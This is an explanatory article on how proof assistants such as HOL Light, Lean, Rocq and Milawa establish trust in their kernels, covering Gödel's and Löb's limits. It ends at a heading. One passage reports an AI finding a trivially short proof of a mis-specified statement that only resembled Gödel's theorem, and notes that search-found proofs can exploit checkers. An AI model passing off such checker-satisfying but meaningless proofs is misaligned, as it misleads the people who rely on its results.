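# Self-verifying proof assistants and compilers: how they establish trust in their own kernels

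## What a proof assistant asks its user to trust

A proof assistant is a computer program that checks mathematical proofs. The user writes definitions, a statement and a proof in a formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows the rules of a fixed logic. Mathematicians use proof assistants to confirm theorems, and engineers use them to show that a chip or a piece of software meets its specification. Harrison mentions in *HOL Light* that Intel used the proof assistant of that name on its algorithms for floating-point division and square roots.

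Proof assistants are large programs, so they contain bugs. Their designers therefore leave the decision to accept a proof to one small part, the kernel. Errors in the rest, including the code that searches for proofs, cannot let a false theorem through, but a faulty kernel can certify anything. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), Harrison asked, "Who checks the checker?" Several groups have tried to answer by using a proof assistant to prove a kernel correct, sometimes its own.

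### A small proof and its check

In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a complete theorem with its proof fits on one line:

```
example : 1 + 1 = 2 := by rfl
```

The statement stands before the `:=` and the proof after it. The proof is the single word `rfl`, for "reflexivity", which amounts to the claim that both sides compute to the same value. Lean builds the natural numbers from 0 and a successor operation, so 1 is succ 0 and 2 is succ 1. Addition has two defining equations, m + 0 = m and m + succ n = succ (m + n). Written out by hand, the computation is

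1 + 1 = 1 + succ 0 = succ (1 + 0) = succ 1 = 2.

The kernel confirms that the two sides agree, and a blue double check mark appears in the editor. Lean's reference manual also shows a failed attempt to prove 1 ≠ 1 with `decide`, which is a tactic, a small program that constructs a proof or part of one. The tactic evaluates the statement, finds it false and stops with an error. If a buggy tactic sent the kernel an invalid proof instead, the kernel would still reject it.

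The statement m + n = n + m covers infinitely many pairs of numbers, so computation alone cannot prove it. HOL Light's proof takes two instructions. The first starts an induction on m, which leaves two smaller goals: the case m = 0, and the case m + 1 on the assumption that the statement holds for m. The second simplifies both goals with elementary facts about addition until nothing remains to prove. Somebody had to recognize that induction would work and which facts would help, since the rules of the logic do not specify either. No algorithm can decide, for every statement of arithmetic, whether a proof exists.

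A kernel checks a proof mechanically, one step at a time. For example, HOL Light's rule TRANS takes the theorems s = t and t = u and returns s = u, and the kernel only has to compare the two middle terms. Checking a long proof can still take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines of Lean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, describes how its writer ran out of memory and had to borrow a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes to compile the proof. Nobody is going to read 13 million lines, so confidence in that proof depends on the program that checked it.

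### Two designs for a kernel

Robin Milner's first proof checker, Stanford LCF (1972), stored each proof in memory as it grew. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, recalls that the laboratory's computer could address little more than one megabyte of memory, which proofs soon filled. Milner's next system, Edinburgh LCF, kept the theorems but discarded their proofs. Gordon, in *From LCF to HOL*, compares this method to a lecturer with a small blackboard who erases early steps to make room for later ones.

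Milner designed the programming language ML so that its type system could guarantee that a theorem had been proved, even after the proof was discarded. In an LCF-style prover, a theorem is a value of an abstract type, `thm`, and only the kernel's functions can create values of that type. Each inference rule is one of those functions. TRANS, for example, has the type `thm -> thm -> thm`. A user's program can call the rules in any order, but ML's type checker rejects a program that tries to create a `thm` in some other way. Harrison's procedure for real arithmetic fills several dozen pages of code outside the kernel, but a bug in it leads to an error message or, at worst, a true theorem other than the one requested.

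HOL Light takes the LCF design to an extreme. Its kernel has ten inference rules, two principles for introducing definitions and three axioms, in about 400 lines of OCaml. HOL4, which belongs to the same family, and Candle, a verified implementation of HOL Light, also follow the LCF design. In *Candle*, Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar verify this implementation using HOL4.

Rocq and Lean keep the proofs. (Rocq is the present name of Coq. Rocq's *All Releases* gives version 9 as the completion of the renaming, and older papers and project names still have "Coq" in them.) In both systems a statement is a type and a proof is an expression of that type. Here is a proof that if p and q hold, then q and p hold:

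```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The assumption `h` is a pair: a proof of p and a proof of q. The expression after `:=` builds a new pair from the same two proofs in the opposite order. The kernel infers that this expression has type q ∧ p and compares that type with the statement. If the user had written `⟨h.1, h.2⟩`, the types would not match and the kernel would reject the proof. For larger theorems, tactics generate the expression, called a proof term, and the user rarely looks at it.

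Because the proof term is kept, a separate program, called an external checker, can check it again. Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk named this possibility the de Bruijn criterion. External checkers are appealing because a sceptic can write one while trusting nothing about the original system except its logic.

The two camps disagree about which design is safer. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) argues for HOL because its kernel is smaller. The HOL systems derive recursive data types and recursive functions from a few primitive axioms, outside the kernel, whereas Lean and Rocq build them into the kernel, where a mistake can make the system unsound. He also knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a soundness error that the original kernel had missed. Defenders of proof terms count independent checking as an advantage, but Harrison points out that an LCF kernel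 can also log its steps for another program to check. Kernel size is therefore the difference that matters most to anyone who wants to prove a kernel correct.

### The chain of trust

Myreen and Davis, in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, list three things to establish about a theorem prover: its logic is sound, its source code is faithful to the logic, and its runtime executes the source correctly. The hardware comes after these, and so does the reader's understanding of the theorem. In order, then:

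1. The logic is sound.
2. The kernel's source code implements that logic.
3. The compiler and the runtime (the support code that runs alongside a compiled program) preserve the meaning of the source.
4. The hardware behaves as modelled.
5. The formal statement means what the reader thinks it means.

These five places make up the trusted base, everything that must be correct for an accepted theorem to be true. Suppose a lift manufacturer wants to prove that its control software never opens the doors while the lift is moving. Unknown to the manufacturer, pressing two buttons at once opens the doors between floors, so the theorem is false. A fault in any of the five places could still get it accepted.

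The user must trust the logic itself, because if its rules permit a proof of False, a contradiction, they permit a proof of every statement, including the lift theorem. Early versions of the HOL system had such a flaw in their rule for definitions. The rule allowed a user to define a constant c as the formula "any two things of type α are equal", even though α did not appear in the type of c. This formula is true if α is a type with one element and false if α is the type of truth values, so a user could prove both c = true and c = false, and therefore true = false. Gordon recalls that the rules had seemed "obviously correct" until Mark Saaltink and Roger Jones independently noticed the problem. A user can also introduce a contradiction by declaring a bad axiom, which is why Lean has a command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on.

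The user must trust that the kernel's code correctly implements the rules of the logic, because the code can be wrong even when the rules are right. For example, in a building with more than one floor, it is true that for every floor x there is a floor y different from x. The logic allows a user to substitute any floor for x, provided that names do not collide. A kernel that fails to check for collisions could substitute the variable y itself and return "there is a floor y different from y". This is a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. Harrison reports that versions of HOL failed to rename variables in this way, and that almost all implementation bugs in the HOL family have involved renaming. Lean's kernel had a different kind of bug in July 2026, when a missing check let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*,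 de Moura (2026) classes it as an implementation bug rather than a flaw in the theory.

The user must trust the compiler and runtime, because errors in either can make the kernel run incorrectly even if its source code is correct. Suppose a user proves that a lift's doors never open while it is out of service, and the kernel compares this formula with the one the manufacturer asked for. If a compiler error made the comparison stop after the first few symbols, the kernel could report a match even though the formulas differed later on. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, describes a real fault at this level. Lean's low-level function for extracting part of a string misbehaved when the requested position was extremely large. This fault helped make Lean 4.33.1 show blue check marks beside a nonsensical short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Ilunga stresses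 that the kernel's soundness was not at issue.

**The hardware.** A stray particle could flip the bit in memory that records whether the kernel rejected the lift proof. Harrison regards computers as mechanically infallible for most practical purposes, since engineers have well-established ways to control such errors. A design fault in the processor is different because it would recur on every run. Even a proof that extends down to machine code relies on a mathematical model of the processor, and the physical chip may differ from that model.

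**The statement.** If the formalisation defines "moving" as "has a speed greater than zero" and represents downward travel by negative speeds, the theorem is true and the proof is correct, but the doors can open during downward travel. Xena gives an example from mathematics of the opposite error, where the intended theorem is true but its formalisation is false. A natural formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and all n ≥ 3, is false in Lean because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. An expert can spot this error in a two-line statement. Errors are much harder to spot in the formal proof that the company Axiom announced of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions behind that statement take up around 5,600 lines of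 AI-generated code, and the blog's writer had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the list.

A proof that a kernel is correct does not address this last problem. Paulson considers it less serious in mathematics, where the definitions usually exist already, than in work on real systems such as security protocols. The classification example suggests that large AI-written libraries are making it more serious in mathematics too.

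### Consistency, soundness and the two logics

A logic is consistent if it cannot prove False. It is sound if everything it proves is true in the intended interpretation. Write ⊢ p for "the logic proves p" and ⊨ p for "p is true". Then consistency is the single claim that ⊢ False does not hold, while soundness is a claim about every formula p:

if ⊢ p, then ⊨ p.

A sound logic is consistent, because it proves only true statements and so cannot prove False. Myreen and Davis use this argument to show that the logic of Milawa, a prover with a small kernel written in Lisp, is consistent. The formula "true equals false" is false in their semantics, so their soundness theorem rules out a proof of it. A consistent logic, however, need not be sound. For example, a toy arithmetic whose only special axiom is that all numbers are equal proves 1 + 1 = 3, but it never reaches a contradiction, because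 a world with a single number satisfies the axiom. Consistency alone would therefore give the lift manufacturer little assurance.

"Sound" also has a narrower meaning that applies only to inference rules. *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, calls a rule sound if its conclusion holds in every model in which its premises hold. A model is a mathematical structure that interprets the formulas. Sound rules can still derive False from inconsistent axioms, so a consistency proof must also show that the axioms have at least one model, which is harder than proving the rules sound.

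Any proof about a logic, called the object logic, takes place in a host logic. Myreen and Davis study Milawa's logic, a fairly weak logic of recursive functions, using the stronger higher-order logic of HOL4 as the host. Kumar and colleagues use higher-order logic in both roles, studying the inference system of HOL Light with proofs in HOL4. Trusting such proofs requires trusting the host and whatever it depends on. If HOL4 had accepted a false theorem about Milawa, the verification of Milawa could not be relied on.

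### Checking the checker

Suppose someone formally describes a kernel, proves in the same system that it is sound, and has that kernel check the proof. If the kernel accepts the proof, that alone does not show the kernel is sound. A kernel that accepts every input would accept this proof too. So would a kernel with a subtler bug, if the proof happened to exploit it, because once False has a proof, so does "this kernel is sound". Even without bugs, a consistent logic of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so such a project must assume something extra or settle for a slightly weaker result.

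Harrison verified a model of HOL Light's kernel in HOL Light itself, and gave two replies to the worry that a bug in HOL Light might invalidate the proof. First, it would be an odd coincidence if a bug that nobody had met elsewhere turned up in this particular proof. Second, HOL Light can export its proofs to Isabelle/HOL, a prover with a similar logic but a quite different internal organisation, which is unlikely to have the same bug.

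The coincidence argument works well for a proof by a person who is trying to get it right, but it is weaker for a proof found by searching for anything the checker will accept. Lean's manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberate attempts to mislead. This matters especially for self-verification, because AI now writes some of the proofs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude wrote con-leche, a new Lean kernel, and proved it consistent under heavy human supervision, and that Lean's official kernel checked the proof. Harrison's second reply, a check by an unrelated system, does not depend on the proof writer's intentions.

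Kumar and colleagues give a more practical reason for the effort. Other verification work depends on the theorem prover, so any confidence gained in the prover extends to that work too. Attempting the proof can also expose errors before it is finished, because it must cover every case the code handles and will fail at a faulty one. For example, Lean's July 2026 bug was also present in lean4lean, a checker for Lean written in Lean, in code that its correctness proof had not yet reached. De Moura says that completing that part of the proof would have exposed the bug.

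## What Gödel's theorems forbid and what they leave possible

In 1931 Kurt Gödel announced that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. HOL Light, Rocq and Lean all implement such theories, so none of them can prove its own logic consistent. But this limit concerns one particular sentence, and a proof assistant can still prove a good deal about its own code.

### The second incompleteness theorem

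Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to any theory T that meets three conditions:

- T is consistent.
- T is effectively axiomatised, meaning that an algorithm can decide whether a given formula is an axiom.
- T contains enough arithmetic.

Such a theory does not prove Con(T), a formula in T's own language that expresses the consistency of T.

Proof assistants meet the condition on axioms because a kernel is an algorithm for recognising correct steps. For arithmetic, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives primitive recursive arithmetic as roughly the minimum for the standard proofs. This weak system has addition, multiplication and other functions defined by simple recursion, and allows induction only for formulas without quantifiers. T need not be about numbers, as long as arithmetic can be translated into it. Some theories below this minimum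 do prove their own consistency. Willard studies them in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) and calls his positive results "boundary-case exceptions". These theories are far too weak to serve as the logic of a general-purpose proof assistant.

T can express claims about its own proofs because formulas and proofs are finite strings, and numbers can encode any finite string. T can also carry out the computation that checks whether a given number encodes a proof of A. If □A denotes the formula "some number encodes a proof of A in T", then Con(T) is ¬□False.

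The proof of the theorem needs three facts about □, known as the derivability conditions:

- P1: if T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ □A.
- P2: T ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- P3: T ⊢ □A → □□A.

P1 holds because T can check any actual proof of A by computation. P2 holds because a proof of A → B and a proof of A together make a proof of B. Proving P3 means carrying out the argument for P1 inside T, which takes about a dozen pages of "tedious tinkering" according to the lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*.

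Gödel also needed a sentence G that is equivalent, within T, to the claim that T does not prove G:

T ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G

A general construction called the diagonal lemma supplies G, by a trick similar to the one that lets a program print its own source code. The argument then runs as follows:

1. T ⊢ G → (□G → False), by the choice of G.
2. T ⊢ □G → □(□G → False), by P1 and P2.
3. T ⊢ □G → (□□G → □False), by P2 again.
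4. T ⊢ □G → □False, because P3 supplies □□G.
5. T ⊢ Con(T) → ¬□G, which is step 4 in reverse.

Suppose T ⊢ Con(T). By step 5, T ⊢ ¬□G, and so T ⊢ G. By P1, T ⊢ □G. T proves both ¬□G and □G, so T is inconsistent. Therefore a consistent T cannot prove Con(T).

Gödel's second theorem depends on how Con(T) expresses consistency. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser introduced a variant of □ that counts A as provable only if A has a proof and no proof with a smaller number proves ¬A. For a consistent theory, the variant picks out the same formulas as □, yet T can prove that False is not provable in Rosser's sense. T has a proof of ¬False, numbered n, so only a proof of False numbered below n could make False provable in this sense, and T can check each proof below n. Such a "consistency proof" does not rule out a proof of False numbered above n.

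*Auto formalisation of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem in Binary Recursive Arithmetic* (Coquand, 2026) describes how Claude ran into a related problem. Claude wrote about 50,000 lines for the proof assistant Agda, and the finished version does prove Gödel's theorem for a small system of arithmetic. An earlier version used a provability predicate that had to include every provable formula but could also include unprovable ones. With that specification, Claude found a very short proof of a statement that looked like Gödel's theorem but was unrelated to it. Agda accepted the proof because it was correct for the statement as written. When a prover is said to have established its own consistency, the first thing to check is therefore how the formal statement defines "provable".

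### Löb's theorem

The lift manufacturer needs soundness, not just consistency. Alfred Tarski showed that a theory of this strength cannot define truth for its own language, so T cannot state its own soundness in a single formula. It can state soundness for one formula at a time, as □A → A. In 1955 Martin Löb determined which of these implications T can prove:

If T ⊢ □A → A, then T ⊢ A.

If A is the lift theorem, T can prove "if T proves A, then A" only when T already proves A. The implication is then useless, because the user could have proved A directly in T.

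Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's in one step. Con(T) is equivalent to □False → False. If T proved this implication, Löb's theorem applied to False would give T ⊢ False.

The derivation also works in the other direction. *Kreisel, Löb, and G2* (Koskensilta 2012) credits this observation to the logician Georg Kreisel. Suppose T ⊢ □A → A, and let T′ be T with ¬A as an extra axiom. T′ proves ¬A, and therefore ¬□A. T proves that T′ is consistent exactly when T does not prove A, so T′ proves its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, T′ is inconsistent, which means that T ⊢ A.

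Löb's theorem limits what a designer can prove when replacing a slow checker with a fast one. The designer may be able to prove that whenever the fast checker accepts A, the slow one would accept some proof of A, written □A. Concluding A from this requires □A → A, which T does not prove in general. The designer has to assume that implication, or argue from outside the system that the slow checker would have accepted the full proof.

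### What a self-proof of consistency would be worth

An inconsistent theory can prove every statement, including its own consistency, so such a proof would be no evidence that a theory is consistent, even if Gödel's theorem were false.

If HOL Light's kernel accepted a proof of Con(HOL), Gödel's second incompleteness theorem would leave three possible explanations: higher-order logic is inconsistent, the kernel has a bug, or the formula does not really express consistency. The first two would give users reason to worry, and the third would not reassure them.

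A consistent theory can also prove the false statement that it is inconsistent. If Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the natural numbers, is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so adding the axiom ¬Con(PA), which states that PA is inconsistent, creates no contradiction. The extended theory is then consistent but proves its own inconsistency.

It is still possible to know that a theory is consistent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, the theorem is about what a theory can derive, and mathematicians have good consistency proofs for many theories from outside those theories. In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic using a form of induction along an ordering much longer than the natural numbers, a principle that Peano arithmetic cannot prove.

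### Five kinds of result that remain possible

Let L be the object logic and H the host logic. Except where a schema requires otherwise, they may be the same logic.

**The code implements a written specification of the logic.**

H ⊢ for every A, if the code accepts A, then L ⊢ A

This result shows that a program follows a list of rules, but the rules could still be inconsistent. In *Steps Towards Verified Implementations of HOL Light*, Myreen, Owens and Kumar proved that any theorem the functions in HOL Light's kernel can build also follows from a formal description of HOL's inference rules. They still had to prove the rules themselves sound. The correctness proof for lean4lean has a similar aim.

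**A new checker accepts only what the old one could accept.**

H ⊢ for every A, if the new checker accepts A, then the old checker accepts some proof of A

Milawa uses a series of proof checkers, each a faithful extension of the one before. The old checker verifies a theorem that any formula A the new checker accepts is also provable in the old one. This theorem does not state that A is true, so it avoids the implication □A → A that Löb's theorem restricts. Any unsoundness in the old checker may therefore carry over to the new one.

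**A weaker fragment is consistent.**

L ⊢ Con(L⁻), where L⁻ is L without some of its axioms

Harrison proved that HOL Light is consistent without the axiom of infinity, which asserts that an infinite type exists. *HOL in HOL* (2026) includes a similar result in Isabelle/HOL. Without the axiom of infinity, a model needs only one individual, and every type built from it is finite. This fragment therefore cannot express arithmetic, so the second incompleteness theorem does not apply to it.

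**The logic is sound if a stronger assumption holds.**

L + S ⊢ for every A, if L ⊢ A, then ⊨ A

Here S is an axiom that L lacks, typically that some very large set exists. The set is large enough to hold a model of L, so the host can define truth for L's formulas and prove that each inference rule preserves truth. Harrison's proof for the whole of HOL Light's core logic has this form.

**The checker is correct if a stated metatheorem holds.**

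H ⊢ if N(L), then the checker for L is correct

The usual metatheorem (a theorem about a logic) for Rocq is normalisation, which means that every well-typed expression reaches a final form if one keeps computing it. Rocq's kernel compares types by computing with them, so without normalisation it might run forever. Normalisation also implies consistency, because a proof of False would compute to a final form, and no final form proves False. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Rocq therefore cannot prove normalisation for its own full theory, assuming that theory is consistent, so MetaRocq's verified checker assumes normalisation.

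A smaller object logic can make that assumption unnecessary. In the Coq in Coq project, Barras and Werner proved normalisation for the Calculus of Constructions, a smaller theory than Rocq's own. *McTT: A Verified Kernel for a Proof Assistant* (2025) presents a kernel for a core version of Martin-Löf type theory, a relative of the logics behind Rocq and Lean. Rocq is strong enough to prove both normalisation and consistency for this theory.

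Harrison wrote that proving the consistency of a proof checker requires a logic that goes beyond the checker's own. Paulson, in *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021), calls the remark potentially misleading because it encouraged the belief that nobody can verify a proof checker in its own logic. He separates the consistency of the calculus, a question for logicians, from the correctness of the code. He writes that "Gödel's theorems have no relevance" to whether the code is correct.

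### The regress of stronger theories

The cheapest way to prove Con(T) is to add it as an axiom. Take ZFC, the standard set theory in which mathematicians can formalise most of their subject, and build a sequence:

T₀ = ZFC, T₁ = T₀ + Con(T₀), T₂ = T₁ + Con(T₁), …

Each theory proves the consistency of the one before it but, if consistent, cannot prove its own. Combining the whole infinite sequence into one theory does not remove this limit, because the combined theory still has an effective list of axioms. Gödel's theorem therefore applies to it too, and the sequence can start again from there. Anyone who believes that ZFC is sound should accept every theory in the sequence, since each step adds a true axiom.

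An inaccessible cardinal is a larger step up the same ladder. Set theorists picture sets as forming in stages, where each new stage contains all the subsets of earlier ones. An uncountable size κ is inaccessible if the ordinary ways of making larger sets never reach it from below:

- a set smaller than κ has fewer than κ subsets;
- a union of fewer than κ sets, each smaller than κ, is itself smaller than κ.

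If such a κ exists, the sets that appear before stage κ form a model of ZFC, because ZFC's operations on these sets produce only sets that also appear before stage κ. ZFC plus an inaccessible cardinal therefore proves Con(ZFC). It also proves that ZFC's theorems about the natural numbers are true, since the model contains the ordinary natural numbers. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC cannot prove that an inaccessible cardinal exists unless ZFC is inconsistent. Similarly, ZFC with two inaccessibles proves the consistency of ZFC with one, and so on.

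Lean has an infinite hierarchy of universes, which are types whose members are themselves types, and Carneiro's set-theoretic model of Lean interprets them using inaccessible cardinals. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino start from the known result that Lean's theory is equiconsistent with ZFC plus infinitely many inaccessibles, meaning that if either is consistent, so is the other. They point out that equiconsistency is weak assurance. ZFC is also equiconsistent with ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC), which proves a false statement if ZFC is consistent.

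Bresolin and Mamino therefore prove the stronger result that Lean's theory and ZFC with infinitely many inaccessibles prove exactly the same statements of second-order arithmetic, which covers natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. So if someone proved the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2) in Lean's logic, a mathematician who accepts the set theory should accept the conjecture.

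HOL Light needs a much weaker assumption. Harrison's soundness proof adds an axiom stating that some set is larger than the set of natural numbers and larger than the power set of every smaller set. ZFC, the standard set theory, already proves that such a set exists, so the proof requires no assumption beyond ZFC.

### Whether this only moves the trust

A sceptic can object that proving L sound in a stronger H only moves the trust from L to H. If H extends L, every contradiction in L is also a contradiction in H, so anybody who doubts L has at least as much reason to doubt H. Harrison accepts that one can still consider his results pointless for this reason.

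The objection is correct for someone who doubts the axioms. A proof of Con(L) in a stronger host H shows at most that L is consistent if H is consistent. H does not also have to be sound. If L were inconsistent, there would be a proof of False in L, which H could check line by line, so H would prove both Con(L) and its negation. The conditional is also useful to people who already accept H for other reasons, as most mathematicians accept ZFC.

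But bad axioms caused few of the failures that users have met. Harrison notes that renaming bugs, the usual kind in the HOL family, lead to a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity. The faulty substitution about floors, for example, does so with only finitely many floors. A consistency proof for HOL without the axiom of infinity would therefore fail at the bug, if it modeled the kernel's renaming code closely enough. HOL needs no extra axiom to carry out such a proof.

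Paulson's advice to leave the calculus to logicians suits higher-order logic, a small logic that logicians have studied since Alonzo Church introduced it. But even there the advice does not cover every failure, because the early HOL rule for definitions, which let a user prove true = false, was a mistake in the logic itself. Proving that the code implemented the rules would not have exposed this mistake, since the code could follow the bad rule faithfully. A soundness proof would have failed at that rule, because no model can make the same constant both true and false.

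## Milawa: a small checker that approves stronger versions of itself

Programs that rewrite formulas or split goals into cases save users a great deal of work, but they are hard to combine with a small kernel. In an LCF-style prover, such programs must reduce all their work to primitive steps, which slows every proof. ACL2, a prover used mainly for hardware and software, avoids this slowdown by letting its large reasoning programs settle formulas directly. As Myreen and Davis note, ACL2 does not separate the code on which soundness depends from the rest, so its programmers must take great care everywhere.

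Jared Davis wanted a prover that could take large steps, as ACL2 does, but had a small kernel. *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2009) describes Milawa, a simplified version of ACL2 built around a small proof checker. Davis proved in advance that Milawa's large reasoning programs accept only formulas that the small checker could also accept, so the programs don't have to justify each result separately.

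### The first checker

Milawa's logic deals with natural numbers, symbols and ordered pairs. Nested pairs can represent lists, formulas and proofs. Functions in the logic look like programs in Lisp, the language Milawa is written in. A user may define a recursive function only after proving that it terminates on every input. Without this rule, someone could define f(x) = 1 + f(x), which contradicts the theorem that no a equals 1 + a.

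On the project page, *Milawa*, Davis labels his checkers A, B, C and so on. Checker A is a function in the logic that takes an alleged proof and returns true or false. The proof is a tree of steps, and each step names an inference rule, gives a conclusion and contains the subproofs that support it. For every rule, A has a short function that tests whether a step uses the rule correctly. Under the expansion rule, for example, P ∨ Q ("P or Q") follows from Q for any formula P. The function for this rule checks that the right half of the new formula matches the subproof's conclusion and that the left half is well-formed.

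A is about 800 lines long. Davis wrote a loop around it that reads commands to define functions, check theorems and switch to a new checker. A and this loop form the kernel, which cannot search for proofs. Davis saw little value in using a prover to check itself, which he compared to asking someone, "Do you ever lie?" He relied on human readers to confirm that the kernel was correct and its logic sound.

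### Provability as a formula

To prove something about what A accepts, Davis needed a formula that expresses provability. Informally, φ is provable if there is an object p such that A accepts p and the conclusion of p is φ. A is already a function in the logic, but Milawa's logic has no way to write "there is" directly. Davis therefore introduced a witness function, w, with one axiom:

If any object is an A-proof of φ, then w(φ) is an A-proof of φ.

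He could then define provability without a quantifier:

Provable(φ) means that A accepts w(φ) and the conclusion of w(φ) is φ.

The axiom guarantees that w(φ) passes this test if φ has a proof, and nothing can pass it otherwise. (The actual definitions also take the current axioms, theorems and known function names as inputs.) The axiom gives no method for computing w(φ), so running Provable as a program stops with an error. Provable is useful only in proofs about provability.

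### One new rule

Checker B, also called level 2, accepts all of A's steps and 26 new kinds of step. One of these turns P ∨ Q into Q ∨ P. Suppose the lift manufacturer has proved "the doors are closed or the lift is stationary" and needs the two halves in the opposite order. A has no rule for swapping them, but it has two rules that together do the job. The propositional schema gives ¬P ∨ P for any formula P. The cut rule takes P ∨ Q and ¬P ∨ R and returns Q ∨ R. The derivation is then:

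1. P ∨ Q, which the manufacturer has already proved.
2. ¬P ∨ P, by the propositional schema.
3. Q ∨ P, by cut from lines 1 and 2, with P in the place of R.

Davis wrote a function, called a builder, that takes an A-proof of P ∨ Q and adds these steps. The builder is itself a function in Milawa's logic, so he could prove that, given such a proof, it returns a well-formed proof object that concludes Q ∨ P and that A accepts. B therefore only checks that the two halves have changed places, without running the builder.

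Before the kernel will switch to B, the user must prove a formula called the fidelity claim:

For every x, if B accepts x, then Provable(the conclusion of x).

The proof is by induction on the structure of x. Assume that the conclusions of all the subproofs have A-proofs. If the last step uses one of A's own rules, adding that step to those A-proofs gives an A-proof of the final conclusion. If it uses a new rule, the builder for that rule turns those A-proofs into an A-proof of the final conclusion.

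A checks a fully detailed version of this argument. Including the groundwork, it involves 421 definitions and 4,188 theorems, and the proofs occupy 1.7 GB. In the log that Myreen and Davis show in *A verified runtime for a verified theorem prover*, the fidelity claim for level 2 is command 4,611 and the switch is command 4,612, after which B checks the proofs.

The claim requires only that everything B accepts be provable under A's rules. It doesn't require B to accept any proofs, so a useless checker that rejected every proof would also satisfy it.

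### The climb to level 11

Davis could not go straight from A to the full prover because the A-proof of the full prover's fidelity was too large for his computers. He therefore added intermediate checkers. Each had to be simple enough for the previous checker to handle the proof of its fidelity, yet powerful enough to shorten the next proof.

The table lists what each level adds. The last column gives the time Myreen and Davis report for checking one sample theorem, which states that Milawa's procedure for evaluating expressions is faithful to the logic. For example, that procedure reduces the factorial of 5 to 120.

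| Level | What it adds | Time to check the sample theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (A) | The primitive rules | Proof too large to build |
| 2 (B) | Simple rules for "or" and "not" | 31,451 s |
| 3 | Rules about equality and basic functions | 5,323 s |
| 4 | Groundwork for working backwards from goals | 2,816 s |
| 5 | Reasoning from assumptions made while rewriting | 3,120 s |
| 6 | The core method for splitting a goal into cases | 2,737 s |
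| 7 | Complete case splitting, with simplification of the cases | 1,874 s |
| 8 | Step-by-step records of rewriting | 1,430 s |
| 9 | Rewriting with unconditional rules | 440 s |
| 10 | Rewriting with rules that have conditions | 457 s |
| 11 | Induction and the remaining tactics | 163 s |

At level 8, a proof that uses rewriting must still record each replacement. From level 9, the checker runs the rewriting program and compares the result, so the proof no longer needs that record. At level 11, a single proof step can run a sequence of tactics. Level 11 also adds the tactic that applies induction to a goal, although induction is already one of A's primitive rules.

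Every fidelity claim is stated in terms of A. The claim for level 3 is that every formula level 3 accepts has an A-proof, even though B checks the proof of that claim.

Davis first worked out the whole argument in ACL2, then repeated it in Milawa's level 11 prover, which no one yet had reason to trust. A version of Milawa that writes out its reasoning translated the proof about each level into steps that the level below could check. Davis called Milawa self-verifying because it found the proofs of its own fidelity. Only checkers that had already been approved could accept those proofs, so neither ACL2 nor Milawa's proof search belongs to the trusted base.

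The sequence contains 2,081 definitions and 13,563 theorems, and its proof files take up 8.4 GB. Davis checked the whole sequence on three computers with Intel and AMD processors, and each run took between 14 and 31 hours. All three complete runs used the same Lisp system, Clozure Common Lisp, so they were better protection against faulty hardware than against a bug in Clozure.

Later, Myreen and Davis combined the proofs into one file of about 4 GB with 520 million distinct pairs, the cells from which Lisp builds its data. The file stores a repeated expression once and refers back to it afterwards. Because of this sharing, Davis's largest proof, of a lemma about the fast rewriting program, takes up only 110 MB on disk, though it would contain more than 19 billion pairs if written out in full. Clozure took 16 hours to process the combined file.

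### Relying on a proof that nobody builds

After the switch to B, a user who submits a B-proof of φ never receives an A-proof of φ. Moore explains in *Milawa*, the abstract of a talk on Davis's thesis, that the A-proof need not be generated because Davis proved that it exists. The builders could construct it in principle, and they do so for small proofs. But for the sample theorem in the table, Davis's attempt to build an A-proof exhausted a machine with 32 GB of memory.

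The user therefore relies on A being right when it proves that a proof exists. A has accepted a proof that every formula B accepts has an A-proof, and running B shows that it accepts φ. Together these establish Provable(φ), but not φ. By Löb's theorem, Milawa's logic cannot in general prove that Provable(φ) implies φ. The kernel's code makes this step instead, by recording as a theorem whatever B accepts after a switch.

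This step is safe only if the logic is sound at least for claims that proofs exist, which is a stronger requirement than consistency. Peano arithmetic with the extra axiom ¬Con(PA), described earlier, is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. Since everything follows from False, the theory also proves that every formula has a proof. A Milawa-style kernel for this theory could therefore approve a checker that accepts every formula. After the switch, the kernel would accept False, which the theory itself cannot prove.

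If Milawa's logic is sound, switching to a higher-level checker adds speed but no logical strength. Given enough time and memory, A could check a proof of every formula that level 11 accepts. No level proves that Milawa's logic is consistent, so the chain does not conflict with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The switch also depends on the Lisp system. The fidelity claim is about B as a mathematical function, but the kernel runs B as a Lisp program. To keep the two consistent, the kernel passes each new definition to the Lisp system and prevents users from redefining existing functions. A bug in the Lisp system could still make the program return true where the mathematical function returns false.

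### Jitawa

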